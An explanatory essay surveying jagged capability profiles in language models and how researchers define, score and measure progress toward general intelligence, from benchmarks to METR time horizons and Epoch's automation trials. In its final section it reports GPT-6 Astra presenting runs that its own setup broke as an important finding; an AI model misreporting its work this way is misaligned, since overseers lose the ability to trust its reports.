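# Uneven abilities in language models as evidence of how far off general intelligence is

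## What uneven ability is and why it matters

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers draw different conclusions from this unevenness about how far off artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, where AGI means an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some see the failures as gaps in an ability that is already close to general, while others think the models have an entirely different kind of competence.

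An extreme case of each appeared in the autumn of 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with the company's language model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it remained unproved for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) recounts in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checking programs had accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had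 certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The failure involves a much more ordinary task, sitting. In October, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reported how well leading vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take in images, control a body. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same model family that helped with the Riemann hypothesis, failed all eight tasks that called for sitting.

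Both cases need qualification. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over months. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that its need for a guide is a reason to think that AGI has not arrived. Opus 5.5 had to work through whatever controls the testers gave it, which is a stranger situation than a toddler faces with a chair. The contrast between the two cases remains, however, because very few people could have contributed much to that proof, while nearly everyone can sit down.

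### How developers make and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain that passes its input through many layers of simple calculations. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion. *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in The Yale Review, describes the first stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "apocalypse" a very low one. A separate program then compares the prediction with the actual word and changes the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. Developers repeat this step over an enormous body of web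 pages, books and transcripts. They don't write in any rules of grammar or arithmetic, so the network learns only what helps it predict the missing word.

This produces a model that imitates text well but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers train it further. In one part of this training, people compare several of the model's answers and pick the best, and developers then adjust the model's parameters to favour answers of that sort. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Sometimes an ordinary program can do the scoring by checking that a proof is valid or that code passes its tests. Researchers call this kind of score a verifiable reward. Such programs are easy to write for proofs and code but hard to write for tactful advice.

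A very small model makes it easier to see how prediction can leave strange gaps. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, only on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each game as a sentence, with sixteen symbols for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop to mark the solution. The training text came from a conventional algorithm's solutions to a million random boards. The model learned only to predict the next symbol, and it solved 99.9% of new random boards. It could not have memorised them, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

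Then Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved. The model made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It lost in the same way on a board that was already solved. The model had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

The training text explains this failure. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million of them would most likely include none. Every solution in the training text passes through a position one move from the end, but such a position had never appeared in training as an opening board. Frontier models, the most capable language models available at a given time, learn from far more varied text, so a toy model cannot show that their failures have the same cause. It does prove that a model can play hard boards almost perfectly and still fail on the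 easiest one.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure ability. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, contains over eight thousand elementary-school word problems, while FrontierMath has hundreds of problems that range from undergraduate work to research. The score is normally the share of correct answers. Bhatia's model would score 99.9% on a benchmark of random boards. That score would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model can play the 15 puzzle.

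That conclusion would be safe for a person. In people, as Mitchell points out, one skill often predicts similar skills, and exams written for people depend on assumptions about the candidate, such as that nobody sitting the bar exam has memorised large parts of the internet. A lawyer's exam result is informative because other abilities tend to come with it, and it is an open question how far this is true of language models.

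### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged intelligence"

Researchers knew long before language models that different things are hard for machines and for people. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests and at board games, but not yet possible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because natural selection has worked on them for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people do it with effort and rather badly, so it may not be very difficult in itself. If he is right, the effort a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

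Something like Moravec's paradox persists. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls robots on 164 manipulation tasks. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depended on understanding what to do, but in only 36% of attempts at tasks that needed precision and 33% at tasks with long sequences of actions. A task could belong to more than one category, so the three success rates are not independent.

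Ability is also uneven in tasks that don't need a body. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models at length, found that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, but the failure it describes occurs in text, where Moravec's account gives no special reason to expect one.

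*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) is the best-known study of unevenness in desk work. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI, to set a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

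About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a niche market. They worked through 18 smaller tasks, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release, and GPT-4 had handled such work well in pretests. The other half advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential to grow. The researchers designed this assignment to mislead. The spreadsheet looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to go wrong when given the materials and instructions unaltered. The researchers meant both assignments to be realistic and similarly complex.

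| Condition | Quality of the shoe work (scale of 1 to 10) | Share of the 18 shoe tasks finished | Correct advice in the brand case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.38 | 82% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 91% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with guidance | 5.86 | 93% | 60% |

On the shoe tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 were also about 25% faster. In the brand case, they were right an average of 19 percentage points less often than consultants who worked alone, although graders rated their answers as more coherent. The group with guidance was right least often, but a gap of that size between two groups of about 120 people could be chance.

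The researchers called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". Tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can lie on opposite sides of it, even within one piece of work, and the professional cannot easily tell which side a task is on. The experiment is old, and it is also limited as evidence about AI because it measured people using a model, so some of the damage came from consultants who trusted GPT-4 too much. The researchers also searched for a task beyond the frontier and adjusted it until it qualified. They showed that such tasks existed in 2023 but did not estimate how common they were.

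The phrase soon moved from describing the work to describing the models themselves. On July 25, 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about "jagged intelligence", the strange fact that the best language models could solve complex mathematical problems and still struggle with some very dumb ones. His example was a model that gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the consulting study, and Karpathy conceded that the wording might have come from there. The small change from "jagged frontier" to "jagged intelligence" turned a practical warning about where to rely on a tool into a claim about what sort of thing the tool is.

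### Two readings of a jagged profile

A system has a jagged profile when it is far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. On the near-general reading, language models already have general ability and lack only separate pieces, such as a dependable memory or a way to keep learning after release. If so, a failure means that a piece is missing, and developers can add it without starting again.

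On the different-competence reading, language models succeed through a kind of competence that is not general, however many tasks it covers. If so, their odd failures are also clues to how they succeed. Mitchell leans toward this reading, arguing that the models' inconsistent and bizarre errors show that any internal models of the world they have are unlike people's.

Statements by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, support both camps. Mitchell quotes him saying in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is learning a model of the world, including people and their motives, a claim that strongly supports the near-general reading. More recently, Sutskever said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

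A single failure rarely shows which of the two readings is right. In one task from *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), people succeeded in 92% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 28%, but the model reached 100% after a correction aimed at that task alone. Someone who holds the near-general reading will conclude that the model lacked only a small piece that was easy to add. A critic of that reading will reply that people had to find the fault and devise the correction, and that a person attempting the task needs no such help.

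The choice matters because it changes how much the models' successes count as progress towards AGI. One conceivable route to AGI is to discover the human brain's learning algorithms and copy them in software. Those algorithms are clearly enough for general intelligence, since people have it. But nobody fully knows what they are, and a system built on them would have to learn language, mathematics and programming from scratch. Language models already have all three. If only scattered gaps remain, that is a very large head start, and it is likely to hold even if developers have to fill each gap with its own clumsy method. The gaps need not be small for this argument to work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees.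 The argument depends on whether developers can fix such shortfalls by doing more of what they are already doing.

If the competence is of another kind, the lead is weaker evidence that AGI is close. Bhatia's puzzle solver was at 99.9%, but a second million random boards would barely have helped it with the board that was one move from finished. Counting the tasks that language models can do would overstate their progress in the same way if the remaining tasks require a different way of learning. Some of the lead would remain even then, because a model that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis might also help researchers find that other way of learning. But language models would then be a tool for reaching AGI, and someone would still have to discover the brain's algorithms or something like them.

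## Choosing a standard of general intelligence and a way to score it

How close language models are to AGI depends partly on what counts as AGI. Researchers have reached very different verdicts on models such as GPT-4, mostly because they used different standards and much less because they disagreed about what the models could do. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best models of the day, including GPT-4, were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) put models of that generation on the lowest of five levels of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4 at 27% on a scale where 100% is AGI.

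### Which tasks, and compared with whom

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions before proposing their own. They agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth is essential, but objected that a model which writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't general enough yet. They therefore defined levels of AGI by both breadth and depth of ability. An "Emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" AGI matches the median adult who has the relevant skill on most of these tasks. The three higher levels require performance at the 90th percentile, at the 99th, and better than everyone's. They thought that "Competent" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it. Their definition requires the ability to learn new skills but not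 a body.

The group declined to specify what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people can't do everything either. The exact threshold can determine whether a jagged model counts as an AGI. For example, a model that reaches the median on 92% of tasks qualifies if the threshold is 90% but not if it is 95%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general and propose five levels of generality instead.

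Definitions also differ over which people to compare a system with. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Such a system doesn't need exceptional talent, but it can't have gaps where ordinary people are competent. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, would require the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis had proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

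The cut-off date in Hassabis's test is clever because it ensures that the system could not have read the answer. But almost no human would pass the test, and a system that failed it could still do every ordinary office job. The system would also have far less text to learn from than current models do, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data more than a lack of originality. A system with sufficiently uneven abilities could even pass the test and still fall short of Minimal AGI.

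### Definitions built on learning

Legg had earlier tried to define intelligence without reference to people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

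Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has about a millionth. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor. In their view, an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, so they want the measure to give higher scores to agents that do.

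By this standard, exceptional ability in a few areas adds very little to the total score. Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It would earn a very high reward at chess, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Its total is lower than that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions earned rewards and usually repeats the best one.

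No one can calculate the score exactly, however, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the ranking of agents would depend on the weights chosen, and Deep Blue would rank first if chess had enough weight.

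Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also emphasises adaptation but compares machines with people. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it at any number of tasks by supplying enough knowledge or training data. If two systems play a game equally well, but one practised for ten hours and the other for the equivalent of a thousand years, the faster learner is the more intelligent. A language model trained on much of the internet therefore gets less credit for each skill. This definition is the basis of the ARC tests, a series of puzzles meant to be unfamiliar to the models.

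By Chollet's standard, a model could learn every ability it lacks and still look far from general, if learning each one took an enormous amount of new data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. The doubt seems right for the question of how far off AGI is, because a system could have the full range of human abilities even if its training had been very inefficient. Learning speed would still matter, but as one of those abilities, since people learn new jobs and a general system would have to as well.

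### A score out of 100

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI counts as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of almost all major individual intelligence tests. The theory grew out of a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across people. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

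The group adapted this into ten domains worth ten points each. The group specifies tasks and gives examples but doesn't fix a set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available and a developer can't succeed just by training on known questions.

| Domain | An example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
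| Reading and writing | Finding a fact in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
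| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, so the table is now more useful for understanding the method than for judging frontier models. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and GPT-5 scored zero in one, long-term memory storage. Tests in that domain include repeating an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before. In retrieval, both models got their four points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none for avoiding invented facts.

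Starting from an existing theory prevents anyone from quietly dropping the domains in which a favourite model does badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with this advantage, but points out that it measures coverage of many domains and does not require transfer to unfamiliar conditions, the ability Chollet cares about most.

The weights are harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage. It would get nine points for speed, although it is doubtful that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. The skills within each domain also have to be weighted. GPT-5 got six points for hearing despite scoring zero on rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing speech sounds, because speech recognition and voice carry most of the weight. Fourati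 (2025) calculates in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that equal weights for the five skills would have given it about 3.3 points.

The list of domains matters as much as the weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in an earlier version of the theory, of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They did so deliberately, to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs, so Claude Opus 5.5's trouble with sitting down doesn't lower its score on their scale. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives half of its generality score to a single sensory and motor domain. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no bodily ability would be a complete AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale but get only 50% on this one.

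Researchers also disagree about workarounds. A model without lasting memory can keep a huge amount of text in its context window while it works, or search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. Their principle is better for judging how far off AGI is, because a clumsy substitute for memory is good enough if it works. Hendrycks and colleagues' stronger argument is a practical one, that keeping everything in the context window takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the system would fail those tasks, and a test of what it can do would detect the gap anyway.

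In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten faculties, but they include attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. The paper proposes giving private test questions to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, under the same conditions. Each system would get a profile showing what percentage of people it beats on each faculty, with no overall score.

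The framework would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, and let the human participants use the same tools. The proposal acknowledges that if a system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz measures its searching rather than its memory. The framework is still only a plan. Its published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and few good tests exist for several of the faculties it adds.

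### Averages, products and the weakest score

People who agree on ten abilities and how to measure them can still combine the scores in several ways. Suppose one system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 90 on all ten. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 90 for both systems. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The minimum is the lowest score.

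| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten abilities at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| GPT-5, with each domain rescaled to 100 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 if its memory storage rose from 0 to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |

The arithmetic mean is reasonable when abilities are useful separately. A company with many unrelated jobs can give a model the ones it does well and leave the rest to people, so being bad at some jobs doesn't make the model less useful for the others.

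The geometric mean fits work in which every job needs every ability. If a job has ten steps, one for each ability, and each score is the chance of getting that step right, the system with a zero never finishes. The system with ten 90s finishes about 35% of the time, so even a system with uniformly high scores can be unreliable. The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to small changes in scores near zero. If the first system's zero rose to 1, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to 63, although the system would still be nearly useless at that ability.

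The minimum is closest to the definition of AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, since a system that lacks any one of them lacks the full range. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule, that the floor of a system's capabilities should determine its level of AGI. Burnell and colleagues agree that falling behind people in even one faculty would show that a system lacks human generality. But the minimum conceals most progress, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get zero. It also depends on how finely someone divides up the abilities, because with a long enough list every system and every person has a zero somewhere.

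Fourati tries to avoid choosing a single rule. His formula raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the pth root of the average. This gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and becomes the geometric mean when p is 0. As p falls further, the weakest scores count for more. He averages the outcome over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7, and GPT-5 drops from 58 (a point above the total in the table) to 24. Under this method, the system with ten 90s still scores 90, while the one with nine perfect scores and a zero gets about 36.

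Fourati penalises imbalance because abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, and because the weakest part often limits a complex system. This is plausible, but it doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, and the range from −1 to 1 is his choice. He also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, one of the puzzle tests, where versions of the model scored between about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales needn't agree. The score also depends on which tests are used. When Fourati applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, none of which tests lasting memory, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 67.

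None of these numbers measures how much time or effort it would take to reach general intelligence. The hypothetical improvement in the last row of the table, which comes from Fourati, raises the arithmetic mean by three points and the geometric mean by 54, but it would take the same work whichever mean is used. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by what they call "amnesia". They recommend publishing the whole profile, but that doesn't show how hard a missing ability is to build either.

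### Whether people are the right yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues model their test on people because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason, but the Cattell-Horn-Carroll domains they use group abilities that vary together among people, and a machine's abilities may group differently. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that parts of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and that AI has or will develop abilities outside their list. They already had to add an ability to the list because a language model takes in text directly, without seeing or hearing it.

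People would also do badly by some of these standards. A score of 100% from Hendrycks and colleagues represents mastery of all ten domains, which they distinguish from having a degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. One milestone that Burnell and colleagues describe is beating the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would reach it. They are related in people, so the true share is higher, though it can't be more than half. A system could fail this test and still be as well-rounded as most adults.

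Because individuals' abilities are uneven, the 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues compares models with averages over many people. It measures each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and limits every value to between −3 and 3. The spread of a model's values is its "jaggedness index". In a small example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the average in a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. The index depends on who is in the comparison group. The mathematics average came from contestants, who are much better at mathematics than most people. Against ordinary adults, the model would probably have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, for an index of about 2.

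A human standard is still hard to avoid for deciding whether AGI has arrived, since the term refers to human abilities, but it is less useful for anticipating what happens before then. Morris and colleagues argue that a model with a few very strong abilities could transform parts of society long before its weakest abilities reach a human level, and that strong coding ability could speed up AI research itself. Such a strength might help developers fix the model's weaknesses, but the designers of a test based on human abilities have no reason to give it extra weight. The scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gives hearing ten points but has no separate domain for programming.

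## Mapping where current models excel and where they fail

As frontier models have improved, their gaps have become harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked whether Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released that November, was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. This standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Mollick concluded that the model was "almost" there. It still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts.

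### Open problems in mathematics

The models' lead over people is clearest in research mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the AI risk researcher djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. Fewer than 32 had been resolved between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in one year. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes the same article's count for the top 300 problems. Of the 95 resolved in 2026, people working without AI resolved seven, and AI systems or people working with them resolved the other 88.

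On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. A typical result took about three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers use, which Leech et al. price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

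One paper, which took more computing than that, came close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver of the strip. OpenAI's model excluded them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis six weeks later.

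OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, however, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. People had solved none of these problems, so the low rate isn't a weakness compared with people. But the model usually failed, and nobody could have relied on it to solve any particular problem. OpenAI also withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

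The figures don't support the sceptical explanation that AI has succeeded because it is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single counterexample disproves a general claim, and a computer can try many more candidates than a person can. But among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release was also about a fifth, 78 of the 372.

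VP ≠ VNP is a good example of a result that nobody could prove by trying cases. Anthropic released the first proof on November 23, and OpenAI followed with its own. Herbst (2026), in *167 Years, Then a Week*, explains that since the late 1970s computer scientists had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answer can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

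The proofs concern two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both combine a huge number of products. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A shortcut for the determinant keeps the number of additions and multiplications below a fixed power of the grid's size. The AI-written proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, which required ruling out every possible method of calculation, including methods no one has thought of. Both companies also supplied versions in Lean.

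Mathematicians had already stated the problem precisely in all of these cases, so the results are much weaker evidence about whether a model can choose a question worth asking. The results also have little immediate use. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would eventually find some.

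### Software and the length of tasks

The best-known measure of ability in software is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

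p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here, t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 40 hours and k is 1. The model would then succeed at 50% of 40-hour tasks, 33% of 80-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 10 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both horizons for each model, and the 80% figure is more relevant to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it closely.

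The horizon grew quickly in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled about every seven months.

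The growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than their length. By January, METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Because there were so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but it estimated the human times for those too.

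*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much errors in the human completion times would affect models' time horizons. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and accounting for those who failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the available data can't rule out.

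A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth in 2026 came well above the flat stretch, so the flat stretch doesn't explain it.

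Time horizons this long apply to software tasks like METR's, and other tasks that take a working week can be much harder. Faisal reports that no model in the November update reached the human standard on open-ended work that depends on judgement.

Models can sometimes handle long tasks outside software, though. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, early choices affect a player's chances much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models struggled to beat the game in the spring of 2026 but won over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty six months later.

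### Professional work

The leading models differ in their strengths. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index and also calculates it separately for some subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked it first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it bad at software engineering. Anyone who judged AI by one company's model could therefore mistake a fault in that model for a limit on language models in general.

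No model has yet met the standard for staff when tested by Epoch AI on the organization's own work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each result against the requirements an employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, averaged 65%.

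In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other language models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every output, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to automating the work.

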